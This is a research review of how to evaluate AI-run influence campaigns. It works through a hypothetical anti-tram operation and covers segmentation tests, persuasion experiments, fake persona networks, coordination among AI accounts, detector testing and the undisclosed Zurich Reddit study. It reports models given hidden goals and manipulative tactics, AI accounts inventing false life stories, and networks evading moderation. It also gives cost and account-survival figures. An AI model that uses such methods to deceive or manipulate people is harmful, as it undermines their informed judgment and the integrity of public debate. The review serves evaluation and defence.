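No evaluation in the public research literature appears to score segmentation as a separate stage. Developers may have tested it as part of larger evaluations, but a combined score doesn't show how well a model does at segmentation. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) gives the model a set of demographic groups and examines the text it writes for them, so the model never chooses the groups. *IO Factory* compares whole simulated campaigns with matched baselines, so a difference in results could come from any stage.

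One reason for the gap is that no single grouping is correct. A tester could divide the town by age, job, street or attitude to change, and each division would be accurate. What matters is whether it is useful for choosing messages. Suppose the company has three messages, and each would raise opposition to the tram by the following number of points on a 100-point scale (the numbers are invented):

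| Group | Share of town | Roadworks | Local taxes | School route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers and staff | 20% | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Pensioners | 30% | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Parents | 30% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the company had only the roadworks message, it could put shopkeepers in one group and the rest of the town in another. That would capture 97% of the variation in the effect between these four groups, while dividing the town into pensioners and non-pensioners would capture only 15%. A test that compared the model's groups with the four in the table would lower the model's score for merging parents with pensioners, even though they respond to this message identically. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), a statistics paper, scores groupings by the share of the real differences in effect that they explain. It can calculate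 that share exactly because it uses simulated data, for which the true effects are known. A tester working with real people would have to estimate the effects.

### A test for the tram campaign

A tester can write the three messages in advance, so that the model's writing skill doesn't affect the result. The model receives information about each participant, forms its groups and picks a message for each one. Suppose it sends the tax message to pensioners, correctly picks out half of the shopkeepers for the roadworks message, and sends everyone else the school message. The tester then compares this with simpler ways of choosing:

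| Who gets which message | Average rise in opposition |
|---|---|
| A random message for each person | 3.5 |
| The tax message for everyone | 3.9 |
| Taxes for pensioners, school route for everyone else | 4.7 |
| The model's groups | 5.4 |
| The best message for every group | 6.1 |

The model beats random assignment by 1.9 points, but assigning messages by residents' ages alone would gain 1.2 points, so the model adds 0.7. The comparison with the best single message also matters, because researchers disagree about how often targeting beats it. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), it rarely does, while *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) cites an experiment in which targeted messages did up to 70% better.

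Testers need large samples to detect small differences. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, a tester needs about 1,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the model beats random assignment, and about 7,200 per group for the same chance of showing that it beats the age rule.

The test can be much smaller if it includes only people for whom the two methods choose different messages. The model and the age rule send the same message to 90% of the town, so those people can't show which method is better. The other 10% are the shopkeepers the model picked out, and the roadworks message works 7 points better for them than the school message. If the tester randomly assigns each shopkeeper one of the two messages, about 75 people per group would be enough. Finding those 150 people would require screening around 1,500 residents.

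The tester could instead give each participant a randomly chosen message and record the results. For any method of choosing messages, about a third of the participants will have received the one it would have picked, and their average result estimates how well the method would have done. The tester can use the same data to score later models without a new experiment, as long as the results stay out of those models' training data.

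Testers can separate the three abilities by changing what information the model receives. If it does well with survey data about each resident but badly with only their posts, its weakness is in inferring what people are like from what they write. To test the model's groups without relying on its predictions, testers can use half the participants to find the message that works best in each group, then measure the gain on the other half. Using the same people for both would make chance differences look like real ones.

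None of this requires deceiving anybody, since participants can agree to take part and know who wrote the messages.

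## Do tailored messages and conversations change people's minds?

An accurate list of voter groups helps the tram company only if its messages change what those groups think. Researchers have tested this on more than 100,000 people in four studies. A conversation with a model moves attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than expert human persuaders manage. Tailoring adds little, and most of the change fades within months. The researchers also paid people to take part.

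### How to read a persuasion experiment

Researchers first ask participants how much they agree with a statement, then randomly assign them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads a message or talks to a model. The control group does neither, or chats about something neutral. Both groups then answer the question again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference between their final answers, called the treatment effect, comes from the message or conversation. Without a control group, researchers could mistake the effect of a news story on the same topic for the effect of the treatment.

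Suppose residents who talk to a model average 58 out of 100 on opposition to the tram, and the control group averages 48. The effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50, so the result doesn't show that 10% of residents changed sides. With a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, a 10-point effect does mean 10 extra signatures for every 100 people.

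The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group received. If it received nothing, the experiment tests whether the model's message works at all. If it received a message written by a person, the experiment tests whether an operator would gain or lose persuasiveness by replacing its writers with the model. To find out whether tailoring helps, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a generic one from the same model. If a tailored message from a model beats an untailored one from a person, either the tailoring or the model could be responsible.

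### Model messages against no message

Messages written by language models change people's attitudes. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

Conversations change people's minds more than single messages do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved attitudes by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same models, usually around nine minutes long, moved them by about 10.

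The finding extends beyond Britain to the United States, Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran experiments for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in those experiments persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Facts also explain much of why some models in the British experiments were more persuasive than others. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, appeals to moral values and other techniques from persuasion research worked less well than facts, and some worked less well than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was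 associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the effect.

Training after the initial stage mattered more than a model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training had effects of 11.8 and 8.6 points, while the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial stage would add only 1.6 points. They also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the first model's replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. So an operator doesn't need access to the largest commercial models, and a developer that tests only its own standard version may underestimate what others can do with a similar model.

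The more persuasive setups were usually less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

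But the false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This matters for defenders because the tram company's fake neighbours could persuade people with accurate figures about roadworks, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

### Model messages against human ones

Earlier AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

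In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans news articles from actual foreign influence operations or articles written by GPT-3, an early model, and measured how far readers agreed with the propagandists' claims. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, though slightly less so than the originals. Under some conditions, the gap closed when a fluent English speaker edited GPT-3's instructions, picked the better articles, or did both. In a policy brief of the same name, Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024) report that articles produced with this human help were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

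In a later study, *Generative propaganda*, researchers showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site. Some were published before the site adopted AI tools and some after. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published much more after the change and that its articles were no less credible or persuasive.

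Current models are more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people discuss British policy issues or a charity with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

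| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the model and see what it would have said in their own past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

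The models' advantage came from how much they could write. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The same limit may explain an older result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or each other for ten minutes. Without information about its opponent, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a person. But its instructions told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little chance to present many facts.

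The size of the models' lead is partly due to the chat interface. Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments couldn't paste in text or start typing until the other person had replied, which Hackenburg and colleagues accept may have slowed them down. A human operator with prepared answers would probably do better than the human persuaders in the table. But if an operator used a model to pose as a neighbour, the persona would not be very believable if the model sent 294 well-sourced words within a second. A model that had to write like a person might be no more persuasive than a good debater, though it would be far easier to obtain.

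### Tailored messages against generic ones

Studies of tailoring seem to disagree. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 used information about each participant to write them a political message in real time. The messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than generic ones did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on controversial American issues. However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political adverts tailored to people's personalities were more effective than adverts that weren't.

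The debate experiment seemed to provide the strongest evidence for tailoring. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who didn't have it. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81 ≈ 0.64). Human opponents with the information did no better than those without it.

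However, this compares GPT-4 with the facts to a person without them. Comparing it to GPT-4 without the facts isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4 (*P* = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and corrected the value to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the 95% interval runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise.

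The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. The 2025 experiments were far larger, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that tailoring added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference that small takes about 19,000 people per group. A small study can therefore find no effect without contradicting a much larger one that finds a tiny effect.

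Sample size isn't the only difference between the studies. They also vary in format, personal data, comparison and issue.

Format probably matters because people reveal their objections in conversation. If a shopkeeper mentions a worry about roadworks, a model can respond to it even if it was given no information about the shopkeeper beforehand. A "generic" conversation therefore becomes partly tailored, which leaves less for a profile to add. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring written messages either.

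The kind of personal data may matter more. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tailored only to demographic attributes, and they expect other approaches to find an advantage. Personality may predict which wording appeals to someone better than age or education does. But operators rarely have personality test results for their targets, and models infer personality poorly from text, so much of any gain would be lost. More detailed data doesn't guarantee a gain. In the 2025 experiments, models received participants' initial opinions and their reasons in their own words, but no method of tailoring added as much as 1 point.

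Tailoring also appears more effective when it is compared with a weak message. It adds less to a good, fact-filled general argument than to a bland advert, and it appears most effective when compared with a message designed for somebody else.

The effect of tailored GPT-4 was statistically significant on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they held strong ones. This is only weak evidence that tailoring fails on polarised issues, because the estimate for strong opinions was still a 64% increase in the odds, with an interval that included both a small fall and a tripling.

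These experiments test only whether it helps to tailor the wording to a given person. Personal data could still help an operator choose whom to contact, which may well matter more for getting people to act.

### Signing, donating and investing

An operator may want people to act, for example by joining a protest, rather than to change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address counted as having signed. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

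The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Both estimates are imprecise. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The second experiment provides firmer evidence on one strategy, emphasizing facts about the issue, because the researchers assigned strategies at random. This strategy changed attitudes the most but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Measuring only attitudes could therefore lead evaluators to misidentify the most dangerous model or method.

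Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This gives the tram company a reason to know who already opposes the tram, even if everyone gets the same wording. It could invite those residents to a protest instead of wasting time arguing with them about costs.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of the 2026 expert experiments. Participants talked to the model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the model by about 21p. Giving a few pence and adding a signature are both low-stakes choices, so we can't infer much about votes from either.

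Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured beliefs and actions in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, steering money into one of two invented funds or promoting one of two invented health supplements. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group turned over cards with one-sided arguments, so the study tests whether the model persuades people more than biased written material does, not more than no message. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned against the promoted position crossed the midpoint of the scale.

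| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A person can cross the midpoint by moving from 49 to 51, so these figures don't show how far people moved. Actions changed less than beliefs. On policy, about 40% of people who talked to the model were willing to sign a matching petition, compared with 34% of those who saw the cards. Donations did not differ significantly. On investments, 60% to 62% staked bonus money after talking to the model, compared with 52% after the cards.

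Manipulative tactics made surprisingly little difference in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30% of the model's messages when the instructions called for them and 9% when they didn't, but the two versions had statistically indistinguishable effects. Both rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants. People's views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, although the model may have used those tactics when it was already failing to persuade. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on readers.

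Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Most of the large experiments on attitudes used British volunteers, so an operator could get quite different results elsewhere.

### Trust over several days

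A persona that befriends someone over a week might achieve things that a nine-minute conversation can't. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) because romance scams depend on it. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were people, but one was a language model. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same general plan. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to the volunteers at the end.

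Participants trusted the model more than the human partner. The difference was clear for emotional trust (*P* = 0.004) and for the average of all the scales (*P* = 0.007), and weaker for how reliable the partner seemed (*P* = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

Those percentages represent ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. Because everyone received both requests, the statistical test depends on how many people installed both apps. The difference is significant at the usual level only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The apps were also different, a puzzle game from the human partner and a productivity tool from the model, and some people may just have preferred the tool. Ten of the 32 people who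 started the study dropped out. The result for trust is more convincing than the result for compliance, but both need a larger trial.

Participants sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. The human partners did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, so the model may have gained more trust by replying more attentively and being more available. That would resemble the finding from the political conversations, where models did better by saying more. It would also help an operator, since a model can give attentive replies to thousands of people at once.

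People can trust a model more without being more influenced by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews two recent experiments in which researchers varied a model's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. These changes affected how much people trusted the model and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on donations.

Distrust of a source's motives does seem to matter. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to those who saw it as politically biased. Whether the source is an AI seems to matter less. In the debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, although they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. If this pattern holds, the tram company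 has more reason to hide that it is paying for the messages than that a machine wrote them. A law requiring labels on AI-written posts would then protect residents less than one requiring posts to name their sponsor.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and reached 2,782 participants, about two thirds of those who had discussed policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When donors received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity conversation, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

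If an effect lost the same share every month and 40% remained after one month, only 1% would remain after five. The models' effect was still at about 14% after five to ten months, so most of it probably fades quickly while a small part stays. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. The lasting part suggests that people weren't only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have little reason to repeat it ten months later.

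The fading may not matter much to an operator trying to sway a referendum, who could hold the conversations in the final week. It matters more for an operation that tries to change a country's politics over years. Such an operation could talk to the same people repeatedly, but these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would persuade them further or just restore what has faded.

### Paid participants and people scrolling past

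Participants in these experiments had set time aside for a survey and expected to read something. The political conversations usually lasted between 7 and 14 minutes. Payment doesn't explain all of that attention, because people in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet on average they continued for seven. But they were still people who sign up for surveys, whereas a resident who sees a post about trams in a social media feed hasn't agreed to spend any time on it.

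If a conversation moves people by 10 points and one resident in 50 has one, the average across the town moves by 0.2 points. If a written message moves its readers by 7 points and one in 100 people who scroll past it reads it, the average across everyone who scrolls past moves by 0.07 points. These shares are guesses, but all plausible values give small effects. This is consistent with the older finding that Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on American Twitter users' attitudes, although those accounts posted messages and rarely had the chance to hold a ten-minute argument with anyone.

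The company would need about 2,000 conversations to move the average in a town of 20,000 by a full point. At the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, including recruitment adverts, that would cost around $7,400. Finding 2,000 residents willing to discuss a tram line with a stranger would be harder than covering that cost. The price per conversation would probably rise as the company ran out of willing people, and those who agreed first might have the firmest views.

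The experiments also had nobody arguing back on behalf of the tram, and participants didn't go home to neighbours who had heard the opposite. In a real referendum, the tram's supporters could use the same models. On the other hand, an experiment with one message or one conversation can't measure what forty accounts might achieve by making opposition look normal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades the people who see it, so for mass persuasion reach can matter more than the quality of the argument.

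## Can language models run networks of accounts and spread messages?

A model could write persuasive posts about roadworks and still fail to run the accounts needed to get them to residents. The tram company needs forty accounts that each sound like the same neighbour from week to week. The accounts also have to avoid being removed by moderators, reach residents who don't already follow them, and argue for the same thing without looking as though one person runs them.

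Reaching many people and avoiding detection are partly conflicting aims. Accounts that repost each other may reach more people, but they also leave a pattern that investigators can find. A test that measured only reach would therefore reward behaviour that might get the whole network removed. Language models can keep up a persona in short replies, and in simulations their accounts often reach most of the audience. The main evidence from a live platform is an experiment that the researchers decided not to publish, and the platform removed most of their accounts.

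### Keeping a persona consistent

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether four small models could stay in character: Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. All four run on ordinary computers, where no AI company can monitor what people ask them to do.

Each model played eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic one on the far right. The personas replied to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In one condition they answered the original post, and in the other, the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total and never refused.

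A copy of Qwen then gave each reply three scores from 1 to 5, for how well its style, tone and political stance matched the persona's description. The models' mean persona fidelity, the average of these three scores, ranged from 4.1 to 4.4. Qwen was also one of the models tested, but it didn't obviously favour its own replies, which scored lowest.

The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. Differences between models explained at most about 5% of the variation in persona fidelity and in a separate score for ideology. When models playing the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona answered a counter-argument, the judge classed 94% to 97% of their replies as extreme, depending on the model. For an empathetic, analytical far-right persona, the range was 37% to 67%. A tester who tries only one persona could therefore badly misjudge a model. All the models were small, so a much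 stronger one might behave differently.

Some of the differences between personas come from the grading. Olejnik had the judge score each reply twice, once with the surrounding discussion and once without it. Including the discussion lowered the average score of an empathetic but sarcastic right-wing persona by about 0.6 points and raised that of an empathetic moderate by 0.2 to 0.5. Without human raters, we can't tell which score is closer to what a reader would notice.

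The personas were more extreme when they argued. The judge classed 42% to 64% of far-left and far-right replies as extreme when models answered the original post, and 69% to 85% when they answered a counter-argument. Persona fidelity barely changed. Tests that use only standalone posts may therefore understate how extreme an account becomes once somebody disagrees with it. However, the experiment didn't test replies to friendly comments, so the cause could be the longer discussion rather than the disagreement.

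Olejnik's experiment supports the claim that an ordinary computer can write replies in character and grade them without human help. This is narrower than Olejnik's claim that influence operations can now be "executed end-to-end on commodity hardware". Olejnik says an automated system needs five components: a model, personas, memory, rules for deciding when to act, and connections to platforms. The experiment tested only the model and the personas. No account posted anything, and Olejnik accepts that the statements about deployment are projections.

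Memory matters particularly for keeping a persona consistent. The model wrote each reply without any memory of earlier ones, and the judge didn't check biographical details, so a fake neighbour whose number of children changed between replies could still get a perfect score.

### Reaching a simulated audience

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) ran influence operations in a network of 1,000 simulated users. Attackers controlled between 0% and 45% of the accounts, and the researchers ran each setting five times. They measured reach as the share of ordinary users who read at least one attacker post. To measure beliefs, they asked a model to answer questions as each user, based on what that user had read, before the campaign and at four points during it.

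| Strategy | Topic | Reach | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new claim | Immigration | Low and variable with few accounts; over 80% when attackers held 30% of accounts | Agreement fell more slowly with few accounts and rose with many |
| Amplify a popular claim | China, Europe and the United States | Usually over 80% at every level | Little beyond a rise that also happened without attackers |
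| Reply against a popular claim | Russia–Ukraine war | Over 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement with the claim fell instead of rising |

Replying to existing discussions looks like the most effective strategy, but each strategy used a different topic, so the topic could explain part of the difference.

The reach figures are less impressive than they look because a user counts as reached after seeing a single post. If 4% of posts come from the operation, a user who reads 50 posts at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. The attackers' share of accounts was also high. The lowest level, 4%, was forty accounts, but the tram company's forty accounts would be only 0.2% of a town of 20,000. The network also had no moderators to remove the attackers' accounts and no recommendation system to demote their posts.

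The study also provides little evidence about whether a model can manage the delivery of messages, because people chose the goals and strategies, and fixed rules governed how the accounts behaved. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the posts, identified the dominant claim and judged which messages matched it. Buitrago López and colleagues describe the threat as hybrid rather than fully autonomous.

A tester also needs to separate the effect of using more accounts from the effect of showing people the message more often, because more accounts can post more. Usman and Williamson (2026) did this in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, using groups of 12 agents. After the first round, every agent saw one adversarial post per round, either always from the same account or from one of four. Among four small models, using four accounts instead of one moved opinions 0.06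 points further on a scale from −3 to +3 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.13). Among three larger models, it moved them 0.04 points less. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

In this simulation, extra accounts did not reliably help unless they increased exposure. Real residents might react differently, because four neighbours complaining about roadworks can look like a consensus.

### Coordinating without looking coordinated

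*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents would work together without a human directing them. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents, half of whom already leaned toward the campaign's side. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested three conditions, each in three runs of 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign's agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also pooled ideas every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

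| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |
| Similarity between agents' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

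Orlando and colleagues conclude that just telling agents who their allies are produces almost as much coordination as joint planning. That may be too strong, because the increase could come from instructions in the prompt rather than from the teammates' names. They write in the main text that the agents received no coordination guidelines, but in the appendix they write that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination".

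Much of the coordination appeared even without the names. When campaign agents had only a shared goal, 82% of the posts they re-shared came from teammates, probably because they were all looking for posts with the same hashtag. If agents had re-shared posts at random and everyone had posted equally often, the figure would have been only about 18% (9 of the 49 other agents).

Coordination made ordinary agents re-share the campaign's posts more often, but comments per post stayed at about 0.33 and the audience didn't become more diverse. The simulation was small and had no detector for coordinated accounts. Platforms look for near-identical posts and overlapping re-shares to find networks, so the behaviour this study counts as successful coordination could get the tram company's accounts removed.

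### Testing the detectors

To test whether detectors would notice such a network, researchers need to know which accounts belong to it. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) built a dataset with this information by adding model-written campaigns about invented events to real posts from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Of the five detectors they tried, those that looked for a single surface pattern found only the campaigns that showed it. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, found every campaign that posted its message often but missed most of those that posted it less often.

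Catching the quiet campaigns also meant flagging many real channels. For the campaign that was hardest to detect, a threshold low enough to catch 8 of its 10 channels also flagged about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 30 of them. These included about 30% of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics and none of the Israeli channels. Some of the flagged channels might not be false alarms, since nobody knows which real channels are coordinated. Still, a platform that acted on these results automatically would silence many genuine speakers, and some political groups far more than others.

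The same detector failed in a simulated version of Telegram. For one type of campaign, it ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones essentially every time on the real data, but only about 60% of the time in the simulation, where guessing would give 50%. This was mainly because one model had written everything in the simulation, which made the ordinary channels about 40 times as similar to each other, by the detector's measure, as real ones are. A network that blends in among simulated channels might therefore be obvious among real ones.

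In the simulation, counting only forwarded posts would miss most of the spread of a campaign's claims through ordinary channels. When these channels followed campaign channels, they forwarded campaign posts at most five times per run, but wrote 24 to 50 posts of their own that restated the campaign's claims. The detector then flagged many of the channels that had repeated the claims, so a platform may mistake people influenced by a campaign for members of the campaign.

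### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested undisclosed AI accounts on real people, again on r/ChangeMyView. They described the experiment in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote comments, and the researchers reviewed each one before it was posted. Forum users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

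The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies won deltas 17% of the time. Replies tailored to personal traits, which another model had guessed from the poster's history, won them 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained on past winning comments won them 9% of the time, and human comments 3%. The difference between generic and tailored replies is well within the margin of error, which is consistent with the small effects of tailoring in controlled experiments.

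The comparison with humans is less reliable because it wasn't randomised. People chose which posts to answer, and many probably put in little effort. The models answered only posts that passed a filter, and another model chose the best of 16 drafts for each reply. A comparison with individual users is fairer, and the tailored replies still ranked ahead of about 98% of the forum's most successful commenters. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, leaving 478.

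Some accounts also invented relevant life stories, including one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This false testimony, rather than the arguments, may have changed readers' minds, and the draft doesn't separate the two effects. Still, the results suggest that model-written comments can persuade people who don't know they are in a study, at least on a forum where people invite counterarguments. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team has apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, so a full peer-reviewed account is unlikely.

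The experiment also gives a rare figure for how many accounts survive. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report, says that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account holders. At that rate, the tram company would keep about 15 of its forty neighbours. The draft says that users never raised concerns that the comments came from an AI, so the filters caught accounts that readers apparently missed. But the filters may have reacted to something other than the writing, such as how new the accounts were.

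When Reddit removed the accounts matters as much as how many it removed. If it removed them at a steady rate over four months, about 21% of the remaining accounts each month, a campaign lasting a few weeks would keep most of its network. But if it removed most of them in their first week, the same campaign would quickly lose most of its network.

### The ethical dispute

The forum's moderators objected in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and profiled users from their posting histories. They would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also said that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" authorised by the ethics commission to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts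 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had harmed the forum because members may no longer trust that they are talking to people.

The researchers replied that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review. It also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

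The researchers are right that people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method protects users, but it can't show how people respond in a live discussion or whether accounts would avoid removal. A study could deceive only volunteers, as Gressel and colleagues did in their week-long trust experiment, to measure how people respond when they don't know they are talking to an AI. Testing moderation would require the platform's cooperation, and Reddit says it didn't know about the Zurich study in advance.

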